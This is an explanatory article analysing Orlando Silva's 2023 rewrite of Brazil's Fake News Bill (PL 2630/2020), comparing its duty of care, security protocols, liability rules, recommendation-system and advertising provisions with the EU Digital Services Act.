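# Orlando Silva's 2023 revision of Brazil's Fake News Bill

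## How the bill came to be rewritten after January 8

Bill 2630/2020 is a Brazilian proposal to regulate social networks, search engines and instant messaging services. Its official name is the Brazilian Law on Freedom, Responsibility and Transparency on the Internet, but supporters call it the Fake News Bill (*PL das Fake News*) and opponents call it the Censorship Bill. The Senate passed a first version in June 2020 to curb disinformation. On 27 April 2023 Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the bill in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, filed a new text with much heavier obligations for the companies. They would have had to study the harm their services might cause and act against listed kinds of illegal content. The text also made exceptions to the rule that largely shielded them from liability for users' posts. It drew on proposals that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's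 government made after rioters attacked the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidency on 8 January 2023.

Silva was the bill's rapporteur, the deputy who studies a bill, recommends how to vote on it and may rewrite it. He had held the same role for Brazil's general data protection law. He was a member of the Communist Party of Brazil, represented the state of São Paulo in the Chamber at the time, and had been minister of sports from 2006 to 2011. His April 2023 report, the *Parecer proferido em plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020*, contains an opinion on the bill and a full replacement for it.

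### The Senate text of 2020

Senator Alessandro Vieira's original bill had 31 articles, and senators proposed 152 amendments to it, according to *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei nº. 2630/2020*, a commentary by Robl Filho, Possa and colleagues in a research group at the Brasília institute IDP. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, counted four versions of the text, and the Senate's rapporteur, Angelo Coronel, made further changes on the floor. On 30 June 2020 the Senate approved a version with 36 articles by 44 votes to 32, with two abstentions.

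The text covered social networks and private messaging services with more than two million users, as the law firm BMA Advogados explained in *Brazil's Senate approves Bill on fake news* (2020). Networks had to publish quarterly transparency reports and label all advertising and boosted content. The bill banned inauthentic accounts and unlabelled automated accounts, and provided for checks on users' identity. Messaging services had to limit how often users could forward a message, and nobody could add a user to a group without prior consent. Article 10 would have made those services keep data on forwarded messages so that investigators could trace them. A new council would draft a code of conduct for Congress to approve, and companies could set up a body to regulate themselves. Courts could fine offenders up to 10 per cent of their group's revenue in Brazil.

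The Senate text covered accounts, messages and advertisements. It did not require services to deal with systemic risk, meaning the risk of broad harm from a service's design or operation rather than from a single post. A social media company could have complied with the whole text without checking whether its ranking of posts helped dangerous rumours spread.

In the Chamber, the first objections were about privacy. Deputies heard 72 specialists in debates in 2020, and a working group formed in June 2021 heard more than 150 in 15 public hearings. Participants in the 2020 debates agreed that tracing endangered individual freedoms, and most thought that collecting identity documents from users was disproportionate and ineffective. Silva accepted both points. He removed tracing, which he thought could lead to mass surveillance and undermine the presumption of innocence. Instead, a judge could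 order a messaging service to preserve and hand over information identifying the first account that other users reported for sending illegal content. He also deleted the definition of an inauthentic account because it might have restricted the lawful use of pseudonyms.

These cuts were a response to criticism from 2020 and 2021 and had little to do with January 8. They left the 2023 text less strict with users, in some respects, than the Senate's version, though it was much stricter with companies.

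### Article 19

Of Brazil's existing laws, the rewrite most directly affected the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's 2014 internet statute. Its Article 19, as it stood in 2023, generally made a platform liable for users' content only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. If someone posted that a named dentist stole from patients, the network would owe the dentist no damages, even after repeated complaints, unless a judge ordered the post removed and the network left it up.

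Raquel Saraiva, a speaker at the working group's first hearing, defended the article because it discourages censorship online. The argument, also made in other countries, is that a company will delete any post that looks doubtful if it risks damages for leaving the post up and nothing for deleting it. Renato Franco de Moraes told the same hearing that the removal system worked well, except in how it notified users. A week later, Márcio Novaes, president of the broadcasters' association Abratel, took the opposite view and called for platforms to have responsibilities similar to those of traditional media, which answer for what they publish. Participants in the 2020 debates had also broadly agreed that Brazilian courts are slow, which is an argument against a rule that makes the injured person wait for a judge.

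Silva's text would have kept Article 19 but added a clause to the Marco Civil making the new law's civil liability rules an exception to it. Companies would have been liable if they had spread the content in return for payment, or if they had failed in their duties during a temporary emergency procedure. In every other case the dentist would still have needed a court order. The Supreme Court later changed the rule in a June 2025 judgment on whether Article 19 was constitutional. It recognised a duty of care for platforms where serious illegal content circulates on a massive scale, as Costa, Brito Cruz and colleagues (2025) report in *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil*.

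### The Democracy Package and the government's draft

The rioters of January 8 were supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the president whom Lula had defeated in October 2022. Before the attacks, deputies had debated the bill mainly as a measure against false information. Afterward, it also became relevant to crimes against the constitutional order, and the pressure to act rose. The legal scholars Coutinho and Kira (2023) wrote in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* that the attacks had made the discussion more pressing.

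The government's first response was separate from Bill 2630. On 26 January the justice minister, Flávio Dino, presented Lula with a "Democracy Package". *Brazil Justice Minister presents Democracy Package* (Verdélio, 2023) described it as a reaction to the attacks. Congresso em Foco reported that the package contained four drafts: a constitutional amendment for a permanent National Guard in central Brasília, a bill to create new crimes and raise sentences, a bill to speed up the seizure of assets from people and companies involved in crimes against the democratic state, and a provisional measure on crimes committed online. A provisional measure is a decree that has the force of law from the day the president issues it and lapses if Congress does not approve it in time.

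Dino denied that the measure would regulate the internet or ban anti-democratic posts. He said it covered only posts that amounted to crimes under the Penal Code or the terrorism law, and summed up the principle as "What you cannot do in the streets, you cannot do on the networks." The idea outlasted the measure. Silva's list of the illegal content that companies would have to work against began with crimes against the democratic state and terrorism, followed by offences beyond those Dino had described, including racism and breaches of public health orders.

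Lula never issued the provisional measure. Arthur Lira, the Speaker of the Chamber, preferred to use Bill 2630, which was already before the deputies and which he had backed since before the attacks. A good argument for using the bill was that it had passed one house and been debated for years, whereas the provisional measure would have put rules on online speech into force before any deputy had voted on them. But the debate had been about earlier texts, and none of the specialists who spoke in 2021 could comment on proposals that the government wrote in 2023.

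Those proposals reached Silva as a complete alternative bill. Robl Filho and colleagues attribute it to the executive branch, count 59 articles and date it to April. Rede Onda Digital's *PL das Fake News confira mudanças na proposta do governo* gives its arrival date as "Thursday (30)", which fits 30 March. Estela Aranha, the Justice Ministry's adviser on digital rights, disagreed with Silva, the bill's rapporteur, about how strict the law needed to be, according to Congresso em Foco's *Definir o conceito de fake news é principal desafio do projeto*.

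The two drafts overlapped from the start, so the sequence of events doesn't settle how much of the final text came from the government. Both made platforms liable for some content, sought to cut off funding for disinformation, and required companies to pay news publishers. According to Rede Onda Digital, the government's main addition was an autonomous enforcement body, funded by a tax on networks and search engines with more than 10 million users, that would write detailed rules, identify risks and set penalties. The government also wanted companies to disclose how they decide which content to promote, and to pay for all copyrighted work, including music, video and journalism.

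Silva's filed text has disclosure rules for recommendation systems and a separate chapter on payment to copyright holders. He dropped the autonomous body in the last days before filing. Only its role in codes of conduct went to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which includes government, business, civil society and technical experts. The committee would draw up guidelines for the codes and validate those the companies wrote. Robl Filho and colleagues count 66 articles in Silva's version, but they were probably reading an earlier draft, because some of the provisions they describe differ from those he filed.

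The bill's duties on systemic risk also suggest the government's influence, though less directly. On 12 April 2023, two weeks before Silva filed his text, the Justice Ministry issued Ordinance 351 after a series of attacks on schools. It directed the ministry's consumer protection secretariat to require social networks to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, in connection with content that encouraged such attacks. The ordinance relied on existing law. Silva's bill would have put the same kind of requirement into a new statute and extended it to elections, public health, discrimination and several other fields.

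### The urgency vote and the filing

A bill under urgency can go to the floor of the Chamber without waiting for committee reports, and Silva had tried for this before. In April 2022 a request for urgency failed, with 249 of the 257 votes it needed. Congresso em Foco's *PL das Fake News terá nova prova de fogo na Câmara* attributed the resistance to lobbying by the large technology companies and to Bolsonaro's supporters.

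A year later Lira scheduled a second attempt for 26 April, then brought it forward to the 25th at the government's request, Congresso em Foco reported. The Chamber approved urgency that day by 238 votes to 192. This was eleven votes fewer than the failed 2022 request received, so the requirement of 257 cannot have applied this time. Lira had used a power under the standing orders, which Correio Braziliense's *Urgência no ataque à mentira* (2023) named as the main reason the request passed. Only the benches of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party and of Novo opposed urgency, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova urgência do PL das Fake News*, while many of the parties now in favour had split in 2022. Still, 238 votes in a chamber of 513 was limited support for a law on this scale.

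Silva filed his report at 10:09 p.m. on Thursday, 27 April. The deputies were due to vote on the bill itself the following Tuesday, 2 May, but the vote did not take place. If they had passed the bill, it would have gone back to the Senate for a final decision before reaching the president.

### The European example

Among foreign laws, Silva drew most on the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, which entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU law and the member states, and regulates how companies deal with such content. Its obligations become stricter depending on the type and size of the service. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content if it does not know about it or acts promptly once it does, and no authority may impose a general duty to monitor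 what users post. Online platforms must also give reasons when they restrict content and let users appeal. Very large platforms and search engines have the strictest obligations. They must assess and reduce systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

Silva's opinion gives short accounts of a German law of 2017 and a French one of 2018, then a longer one of the EU's Digital Services Act. He calls the Act the law "that most interests us" and goes through it almost article by article. After a brief discussion of the United States, he concludes that it is urgent to rebalance the digital environment. He argues that Brazil may and should regulate platforms because other democracies have done so. This precedent answers the charge that such rules are alien to a free country,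 but it doesn't show that the rules work, which nobody knew in April 2023. The European Commission named the first very large services under the Act on 25 April, the day of the urgency vote in Brasília, and they had four months to comply.

Robl Filho and colleagues compare an American model of regulation with a European one. The American model grants companies broad immunity both for what users post and for what the companies remove. Under the European model, the state regulates companies' procedures rather than judging individual posts. It requires them to moderate carefully and openly, under independent supervision. The group places Silva's duty of care close to the European model, but it also describes supervision as part of what makes that model work, and Silva had removed supervision from the bill.

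Some specialists had doubted that European ideas would work in Brazil. Ana Paula Bialer told the working group in August 2021 that Brazil needed to adapt foreign concepts to its own circumstances. She preferred self-regulation, though she also used a European example, the EU's code of conduct. Silva did not always present the bill as following other countries' lead. Before the urgency vote he told Congresso em Foco that Brazil was "the first country to raise the concept of disinformation", which is hard to reconcile with his own report, where he describes a French law against the manipulation of information. After the cancelled vote he based his argument on the companies' conduct instead, telling Brasil de Fato that monopolies were trying to bring Congress to its knees.

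His summary of the DSA also contains mistakes. He wrongly gives the date of entry into force as 22 November 2022, which is a harmless error. He equates the DSA's "trusted flaggers" with fact-checkers, but trusted flaggers report illegal content, and false statements are often legal. His most serious mistake is to say that Articles 7 and 8 require companies to look for illegal content on their own initiative. Article 7 protects companies that choose to look for it, and Article 8 forbids any general obligation to do so. A deputy who relied on the summary would have missed one of the European law's main safeguards for speech.

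Silva's text also sets a lower threshold, relative to population, than the DSA's top layer. It applies to services averaging more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil, about 5 per cent of the country's 203 million people. The DSA's top layer begins at 45 million monthly users, about 10 per cent of the EU's population of nearly 450 million. One speaker at the working group's hearings had asked for a minimum of about 21 million registered users, which would have been close to the European proportion.

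A platform with 30 million users in the EU is exempt from the duties on systemic risk but still has to handle complaints and explain its decisions. In Silva's bill, the threshold decided whether the law applied to a service at all, so a network with nine million users in Brazil would have had none of the new duties, however much harm it did. Coutinho and Kira noted that the bill based its threshold only on user numbers and ignored market power, unlike the Digital Markets Act, the EU's separate law on dominant platforms.

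## Risk assessment, duty of care and the security protocol

The bill would have required the services it covered to assess the risks they created and act against seven kinds of illegal content. In an emergency, they could also have been liable for damages over posts that users had reported. Silva put these duties in Articles 6 to 15 of his text, and Article 16 created the reporting tool that the emergency rules relied on.

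### Risk assessment

Under Article 7, companies had to identify and evaluate the systemic risks from each service's design or operation, considering each risk's severity and likelihood. They had to publish the assessment every year, and again before launching any feature that could have a critical effect on those risks. For instance, a network planning to add live video would first have had to publish an assessment of whether people might use it to broadcast an attack.

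The assessment had to cover at least five groups of risk. The first was the spread of the illegal content listed in Article 11. The second was harm to freedom of expression, the press and media pluralism. The third covered violence against women, racism, risks to public health, children and older people, and anything with serious consequences for physical or mental well-being. The fourth was threats to the democratic state and fair elections. The fifth was discrimination, whether through the use of sensitive personal data or through disproportionate effects on people with particular characteristics.

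For each group, companies had to examine the role of their recommendation and other algorithms, moderation, terms of use and advertising systems. They also had to consider deliberate manipulation, such as the use of fake or automated accounts.

Article 8 obliged companies to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. They could redesign a feature, retest an algorithm, change their terms, handle complaints faster or, where necessary, remove content. Any automated tools they used needed safeguards, especially human supervision. Article 9 required companies to give access to relevant data on request, but did not specify who could request it. Article 10 required them to report on the risks and the measures taken.

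Most of this came from Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require a yearly assessment, another before any feature with a critical impact, and a similar range of remedies. The design factors are nearly the same, and Costa and colleagues say the bill's language and duties closely match the European text. Silva explicitly mentioned racism and older people, but left out privacy and consumer protection, which are on the European list. He also set a stricter timetable for publication, since very large platforms in the EU publish their assessments only after an audit.

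### The duty of care

Article 11 imposed a duty of care: companies had to act diligently to prevent and reduce illegal practices on their services, and to improve their efforts against users' content that might constitute:

- crimes against the democratic state, as defined in the Penal Code
- terrorism, or preparation for it
- inducing, inciting or assisting suicide or self-harm
- crimes against children and adolescents, or inciting or glorifying such crimes
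- racism
- violence against women, including political violence
- obstructing or opposing health measures during a national public health emergency.

Robl Filho and colleagues, writing about an earlier draft, defended the list by arguing that every item was already a crime. This isn't quite true of the filed version. The last item refers to a 1977 statute on health infractions, which carry administrative penalties, and the word "opposing" could be stretched to cover a post urging neighbours to ignore a quarantine.

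An assessment of compliance had to consider the company's reports, any data it had supplied and its handling of complaints. It had to cover the company's efforts as a whole, not isolated cases. A network that removed most posts encouraging suicide but missed a few would therefore have complied. Silva said he wanted to avoid penalties over single items or small groups of them. The penalties for a general failure, set out in Article 47, ranged from a warning to fines and temporary suspension of the service.

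The DSA has no such list, since it leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. The closest European model is the German law of 2017, which also refers to particular articles of a penal code, including those on threats to democracy. Unlike Silva's duty of care, the German law sets deadlines. Networks have 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal content and generally seven days to remove other illegal content.

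The bill also had no equivalent of Article 8 of the DSA, the ban on general monitoring that Silva had misread. Robl Filho and colleagues supported the duty of care but wrote that it involved "specific monitoring" of potentially illegal content. A company can hardly prevent the spread of seven kinds of content without scanning posts for them, and nothing in the bill stopped an authority from treating a failure to scan as negligence. On messaging services, the duties applied only to channels open to the public, so encrypted chats and closed groups were exempt.

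### The security protocol

The third mechanism was a temporary administrative procedure called a security protocol. Article 12 allowed an authority, which the bill did not name, to open one when a risk described in Article 7 was imminent or when a company's response was negligent or insufficient. A protocol could last up to 30 days, and the authority could extend it by up to 30 more if it showed that milder measures were not enough. From then on, the authority had to review the protocol every 30 days and justify any continuation with concrete facts. The bill set no maximum number of renewals.

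Article 14 required the authority, when it decided to open a protocol, to set out its evidence of an imminent risk, name the companies affected and point to signs that they had been negligent or had done too little. The authority also had to define the subjects for which companies could become liable, set the protocol's duration, list the problems that the companies' measures had to address and provide a summary for users.

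Articles 12 and 14 don't quite match. Article 12 required either an imminent risk or a poor response, while Article 14 required evidence of both. In his explanation, Silva gave a third version, in which a breach of the risk assessment rules could justify a protocol. A company could have used these inconsistencies to challenge a protocol in court.

Once the authority had notified a company, Article 13 allowed claims against it for harm caused by users' content on the chosen subjects, provided the company had known of that content. Under Article 16, any user could report potentially illegal content, giving reasons, and the registered report was "necessary and sufficient" proof of knowledge. A company therefore could not plead that nobody had read the report, but it was not liable for posts that nobody had reported. Liability was joint and applied only while the protocol lasted. The injured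 person could seek the full amount from the company, which could then recover a share from the author.

The DSA also provides for emergencies in Article 36. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can require very large platforms to assess their contribution to a serious threat to public security or public health and take measures against it. The requirement can last up to three months and be extended once, by up to three more. The companies choose the measures, and the procedure does not change their liability.

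A platform's liability under the DSA depends on the Article 6 exemption for hosting services, which a company loses if it learns of illegal content and does not act promptly. In *Emerging Regulations on Content Moderation and Misinformation Policies of Online Media Platforms*, Machado and Aguiar trace this rule to the E-commerce Directive of 2000. The rule is stricter than Silva's in one respect, because a platform can lose its protection at any time, not only during an emergency.

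Under the European rule, a notice proves knowledge only if a diligent company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Silva's text had no such requirement, so a mistaken or malicious report would have proved knowledge just as a sound one would. Article 13 also gave the company no time to respond. In his explanation, Silva wrote that a company would be liable if it knew of the content and had not taken the measures the law required, but he left the second condition out of Article 13.

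### How the liability rules clash

Article 6(II) also dealt with liability during a protocol. It made companies jointly liable for harm from users' content when they breached the duty of care. This depended on whether a company's conduct was careless in general, rather than on whether it knew about a particular post, which was the test in Article 13. It is hard to see how a judge would have applied Article 6(II) by itself, because Article 11 ruled out judging the duty of care on isolated cases and a claim for damages is nearly always about one.

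The two rules also differed in scope. An authority would have chosen the subjects of a protocol from the five groups of risk, which cover much more than the seven kinds of illegal content in Article 11. If it opened a protocol on election integrity, users might report posts that broke electoral law but fell outside those seven kinds. The company would then have known about the posts, but its duty of care would not have covered them.

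The relationship between Articles 6 and 13 matters because Article 55 of the bill created an exception to Article 19, the rule that normally required a court order, only for liability under Article 6. If Article 13 was a separate ground for claims, Article 19 still applied to it, and a protocol would have added almost nothing. The more plausible reading combines the two articles. A claimant would then have needed a protocol, a registered report, proof of harm and proof that the company had neglected its duty of care in general. Few individuals could have gathered evidence of such general neglect.

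Costa and colleagues call the protocol a "modulator" of liability. They criticise the drafters for mixing two approaches, creating both duties for an authority to enforce and new grounds for lawsuits, and think this happened because the drafters were unsure which to choose. They prefer clear rules on companies' procedures, set in advance and supervised by a regulator. Such rules would at least have avoided using a general standard to decide individual claims.

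### A call to storm public buildings

Suppose a social network has 40 million users in Brazil. On a Thursday, several accounts post a video urging people to gather in a state capital on Sunday and storm the legislature. The recommendation system shows it to people who watch political videos, and thousands repost it. On Sunday, a crowd breaks in and injures a guard.

Under Article 19 alone, as it stood in 2023, the network could delete the video under its own terms of service but had no duty to do so. A prosecutor might obtain a court order on Friday identifying particular posts. If the network removed those posts but left the copies, it would owe the guard nothing, and its recommendation system would be irrelevant to the case.

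Under the duty of care, an authority could examine the network's conduct that week. It might ask whether anyone was handling reports on Saturday night and whether the network had changed its recommendations once the video began to spread. The network could be fined if it had ignored thousands of reports, but it would have complied if it had removed most copies and missed some. The guard would still have no claim against the network, because no security protocol was open.

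The network's lawyers might also argue that the video was not on the list. The item on children expressly includes incitement, but the item on the democratic state does not, and public incitement is a separate offence in the Penal Code. Prosecutors could reply that people who organise an attack take part in the crime itself. The bill should have left no doubt about an example so close to January 8.

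Now suppose the authority opens a 15-day protocol on Thursday night, covering calls to invade public buildings. A user reports the video on Friday, and it is still up on Sunday. The guard could sue both the network and the person who posted the video, but would have to prove that the video contributed to the injury and, on the combined reading, that the network had been careless in general. The claim would fail if the attackers had seen only a copy that nobody reported, or if they had organised in a closed messaging group. All of this depends on the authority reaching a reasoned decision, with evidence, in the few hours after the first posts.

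### Start dates

Article 60 would have brought the mechanisms into force in a strange order. The duty of care, the reporting tool and the liability rule in Article 6 would have applied as soon as the law was published, the articles on protocols after 90 days, and risk assessment after 12 months. Silva's explanation gives the same dates for these provisions but delays the penalties in Article 47 by 90 days, while the final articles apply them immediately.

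During the first year, a company could have been fined for breaching its duty of care before it had to produce the risk and transparency reports meant to show whether it had complied. Of the evidence listed in Article 11, only the company's handling of complaints would have been available, and the minimum requirements for complaints depended on a regulation that did not yet exist. An authority could also have opened a security protocol over an Article 7 risk about nine months before any company had to assess such risks. Silva may understandably have wanted the rules on urgent dangers to apply first, but he did not explain the timing.

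### Over-removal

Machado and Aguiar, of the Brazilian research group Instituto Vero, warn that duties of care in general make companies decide what is legal, though companies lack the legitimacy to judge political speech. The volume of posts pushes them towards automated tools, which can suppress speech on a large scale, and stricter rules make removal the cheaper choice. Machado and Aguiar also cite some evidence against this, an early study of the German law published by the Counter Extremism Project. It found neither a very large number of takedown requests nor a habit of deleting posts before assessing them. But the publisher campaigns for stronger action against extremist content, and the German law fined networks for failures of procedure rather than making them pay damages for each reported post.

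Silva's text required companies to tell users why they had restricted a post, review the decision on request and reverse mistakes. After a security protocol, companies had to keep the content they had blocked, and a public report was due within 30 days. Companies that had abused the measures faced penalties. Together with the rule on overall effort, these protections are a fair answer to the objection as it applies to the ordinary duty of care.

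The bill's safeguards against wrongful deletion would have been weaker during a security protocol, which would have restored the incentive to delete that Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet held in check. Any sensible legal department would have advised deletion, because a company that deleted a lawful post usually risked only having to restore it. Article 48 of the bill exempted individual moderation decisions under a company's own terms from penalties unless the company systematically ignored users' procedural rights.

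The deputy and former prosecutor Deltan Dallagnol applied the objection to religion. According to CPAD News, he claimed that the duty to act preventively could lead to a ban on Bible verses, and listed passages from Leviticus, Proverbs and Romans, among others. Silva's text protected the full exposition of religious doctrines and sacred books as a principle, and stated that the law's restrictions did not limit religious expression. An outright ban was therefore very unlikely. Principles bind judges more than they reassure moderators, though, and a company facing a report that called a verse on homosexuality racist might still have deleted the post. (Brazil's Supreme Court has treated homophobia as a form of racism since 2019.)

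### Vague risks and power over speech

Google posted a message on its search page saying the bill could "increase confusion about what is true or false in Brazil". Cleber Toledo's *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos a favor* reports that the message linked to an article by Marcelo Lacerda, Google's director of government relations. The charge doesn't fit Article 11, which concerns illegal content rather than falsehood, but it has more force against Article 7. A false claim about a vaccine can be legal and still be a risk to public health, and companies would have had to decide how far to limit its reach.

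Free-speech advocates have criticised the DSA on the same point. In *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning for Freedom*, Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023) examined a Commission report on Russian disinformation that treated anything posted by Kremlin-aligned accounts as a potential systemic risk, even if the accounts had no link to the Russian state. They feared that companies would respond with automated filters that also caught lawful speech, and they objected that the Commission is a political body. In July 2023, during riots in France, Commissioner Thierry Breton suggested that platforms could face shutdowns if they did not act against problematic content. He backed down after protests from civil society.

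Silva designed the protocol for events such as riots. He did require companies to assess risks to free expression too, and he required the authority to give its reasons for using the protocol and define the subjects it covers. But he also made the same broad categories of risk the basis for civil liability, which the DSA does not do. The criticism of the DSA therefore applies more strongly to his bill.

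Costa and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper from the research centre InternetLab as an example, recall that civil society groups had urged the Senate to leave out content duties enforced by a public body because they feared giving such powers to Bolsonaro's government. In September 2021 Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure that would have stopped networks from removing posts without a "just cause" defined by law, which could have protected false health claims and spam. Supporters of Silva's bill who trusted Lula's government with security protocols therefore had to consider how a later government might use them.

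Some lawyers thought the alarm was unfounded. The Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB, 2023) called the censorship arguments false and blamed an alliance of technology companies and the far right for blocking the vote. Robl Filho and colleagues offered a more substantial defence. Besides likening Article 11 to European regulation of procedures, they argued that the idea was already familiar in Brazilian law. The Civil Code imposes liability without fault on those whose normal activities create risks for others, and the Superior Court of Justice had applied this rule to a bank that opened an account for someone using stolen documents.

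The comparison with the bank is only partly convincing. A bank can check a document against a record, but people often disagree about whether an angry post about Congress is a crime. Liability without fault is also the opposite of a duty that a company fulfils through reasonable effort.

### Stricter and milder proposals

Justice Alexandre de Moraes and the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, had suggested harsher amendments that would have made companies jointly liable if they did not immediately remove certain content, including anti-democratic acts and hate speech. Silva left these out, but Costa and colleagues report that the court put a nearly identical rule into its own resolution for the 2024 municipal elections.

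The main rival proposal from the other side was Bill 2120/2023, which the deputy Mendonça Filho also offered as a replacement for Silva's text. Costa and colleagues describe it as an attempt to water down the stricter parts of Bill 2630. Mendonça Filho's bill required transparency, effective moderation, and tools for reporting and removing posts that broke a company's terms. To protect children, it added safe default settings and parental controls. A company became liable for incitement to serious crimes, such as child exploitation and fraud, only after a notice from the Public Prosecutor's Office. Even then, its liability was secondary, so the injured person had to pursue the post's author first.

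If that bill's serious crimes included an attack on a legislature, a prosecutor could have notified the network about the storming video on Friday without waiting for anyone to open a protocol. Prosecutors are less likely than anonymous users to send mistaken or malicious notices, so companies would have had less reason to delete lawful posts. But prosecutors have limited capacity, and they would have had to find and report the calls themselves while thousands of people were copying them. The guard could have sought compensation from the network only if the person who posted the video was unable to pay.

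## Rules on recommendation systems and advertising

In Silva's text, Articles 21 and 22 covered recommendation systems, Articles 26 to 30 covered advertising, and Article 6(I) made companies jointly liable for harm from content they were paid to spread.

Silva justified the bill partly with a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his summary, the most viewed 1 per cent of false stories can reach up to 100,000 people on average, while true ones rarely reach more than 1,000. The study tracked how users reposted stories on Twitter and did not test how the site ranked posts, so it is stronger evidence for concern about false stories than for rules on recommendation systems.

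### Recommendation systems

Article 21 required companies to include in their terms of use a general description of their recommendation algorithms, the main parameters that determined what each user saw, and the options for changing them. In describing the parameters, companies had to explain why the service suggested certain content and how it balanced its criteria. A video site, for example, might have had to disclose that it gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they like; saying that it recommends "relevant" videos would not have been enough.

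Article 27 of the DSA requires almost the same of online platforms. Silva's version also covered search engines and messaging services but, unlike Article 27, exempted trade and industrial secrets.

Companies that recommended content by profiling, which means processing personal data to group people or predict their behaviour, also had to offer a display that did not use profiling. A social network could have complied with a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Article 38 of the DSA places the same duty on very large platforms and search engines. Neither the bill nor the DSA makes the alternative the default, so people who never open their settings would keep the profiled feed.

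Two of Silva's rules have no counterpart in the DSA. One required services to keep autoplay off until the user turned it on, except for music and users' own playlists, and barred companies from encouraging people to change the setting. The other required services to mark recommended items in real time, to distinguish them from content the user had selected. These labels would have been useful on a network that mixes suggested posts with posts from friends, but on an app that recommends nearly every video, they would have appeared almost everywhere and told users little. The article also left unclear whether a friend's post counted as recommended if an algorithm had moved it to the top.

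Article 22 required companies to describe how they kept their automated systems secure, accurate and free of unlawful discrimination. The terms of use, which few people read, also had to include this information. At a 2021 hearing, José Renato Laranjeira of the internet policy laboratory LAPIN had argued that transparency should suit its audience. An annex to the bill, which would apply until a regulation replaced it, came closer to this. It required companies' half-yearly reports to state the goals of their recommendation systems, the kinds of content these systems prioritised, how many users chose different settings, and how results varied between demographic groups. These requirements went further than those for the DSA's public reports, which deal mainly with moderation.

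### Data for researchers

Article 25 gave scientific, technological and innovation institutions free access to disaggregated data for academic research. This access also covered information about the algorithms that companies used for moderation, recommendation and advertising, and data on how those algorithms affected what users saw. A university could have studied, for example, whether a network recommended false medical claims more often to older people.

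Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who want non-public data from a very large service need approval from a national regulator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to publicly available data.

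Silva's article allowed a wider range of research than EU law does and required no prior approval, but its right of access was probably weaker in practice. It set no deadline for companies to respond and no procedure for disputes, leaving the details to a later regulation. A company could have refused a university's request by invoking trade secrets. In the EU a company can raise the same concern, but the regulator decides whether to change the request.

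### Labels, archives and identity checks

The bill distinguished between platform advertising, in which someone pays the platform to extend the reach of content, and user advertising, in which someone pays an account holder, such as an influencer who promotes a shampoo. Article 26 required labels on both. For platform advertising, the label had to identify the advertiser or the user who paid for the boost, and the advertisement had to let people find out why they were seeing it and how to change the targeting. Article 26 of the DSA is nearly identical on these points, and it also requires platforms to let users declare commercial content.

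The European article also bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. Silva left this rule out, so his text had no specific ban for adults, although Brazil's general data protection law already restricted the use of such data.

Companies also had to publish an archive of all advertisements and boosted posts, showing their full content, who paid for them, the general characteristics of the audience and how many people they reached. Because the archive covered every advertisement, a company could not have left one out by failing to recognise it as political. Meta, for example, at first failed to classify Google's advertisements against the bill as political, according to *Brazil*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies.

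Article 39 of the DSA requires a similar archive, but only from very large services. The archive must be searchable and keep each advertisement until a year after it last appeared. Silva's version required open technical standards, but it set no minimum period for keeping advertisements and let companies wait up to six months between updates. An official election campaign in Brazil lasts about seven weeks, so voters might not have been able to find campaign advertisements in the archive until after the election.

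Silva's text went further than the DSA in other respects. Article 27 required an identity document from every advertiser and from anyone who paid on the advertiser's behalf. Companies had to keep these details confidential, apart from what the label and archive disclosed, unless a court ordered otherwise. The DSA requires identity checks only for traders on online marketplaces. Article 28, which has no equivalent in the DSA, gave each user a six-month history of the advertisements shown to their account, with the profiling criteria behind each one. At the 2021 hearings, Diogo Moyses Rodrigues of the consumer group Idec had asked for targeting and boosting to be public.

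Article 29 required foreign companies to sell advertising for the Brazilian market through their representative in Brazil, under Brazilian advertising law. Article 30 mostly restated existing law by requiring companies that shared users' data with third parties for commercial gain to respect the data protection and competition statutes.

The bill left a gap in its coverage of programmatic advertising platforms, the automated exchanges that sell space on other companies' sites. Articles 26 and 27 placed duties on them, but Article 2 did not list them among the services the bill covered, and Article 47 provided penalties only for providers, so an independent exchange could have argued that nobody had the power to fine it.

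### Children and adolescents

Article 40 banned companies from building behavioural profiles of children and adolescents to target advertising at them, including profiles based on data about groups or data from age checks. Article 28 of the DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but it does not require them to collect more data to find out.

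Silva required companies to take reasonable technical measures to verify users' ages. This would have made it harder for a company to claim it didn't know a user's age, but a service can hardly identify its younger users without checking adults too. Such checks are hard to reconcile with his removal of the Senate's identity checks on users. He required companies to respect privacy when checking ages but didn't explain how.

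### Liability for paid reach

Article 6(I) was much simpler than the liability rules for security protocols. A person harmed by content that a company distributed through platform advertising could sue the company without a court order, a user's report or an open protocol, and the article did not mention carelessness. Under the article, companies "may" be liable, but Silva wrote in his explanation that they "will" be. A judge might have had to decide whether a company that had properly checked an advertisement was still liable.

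Silva defended the rule in August 2023 before Congress's advisory council on communications. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), he argued that when someone pays for reach, responsibility for harm should fall on both the author and "the platform that spreads that content in return for payment". He called the change reasonable and maintained that Article 19 was constitutional. Congresso em Foco's *Big techs praticaram abuso de poder contra PL das Fake News* reports that in October he put the rule first among three advances he considered necessary.

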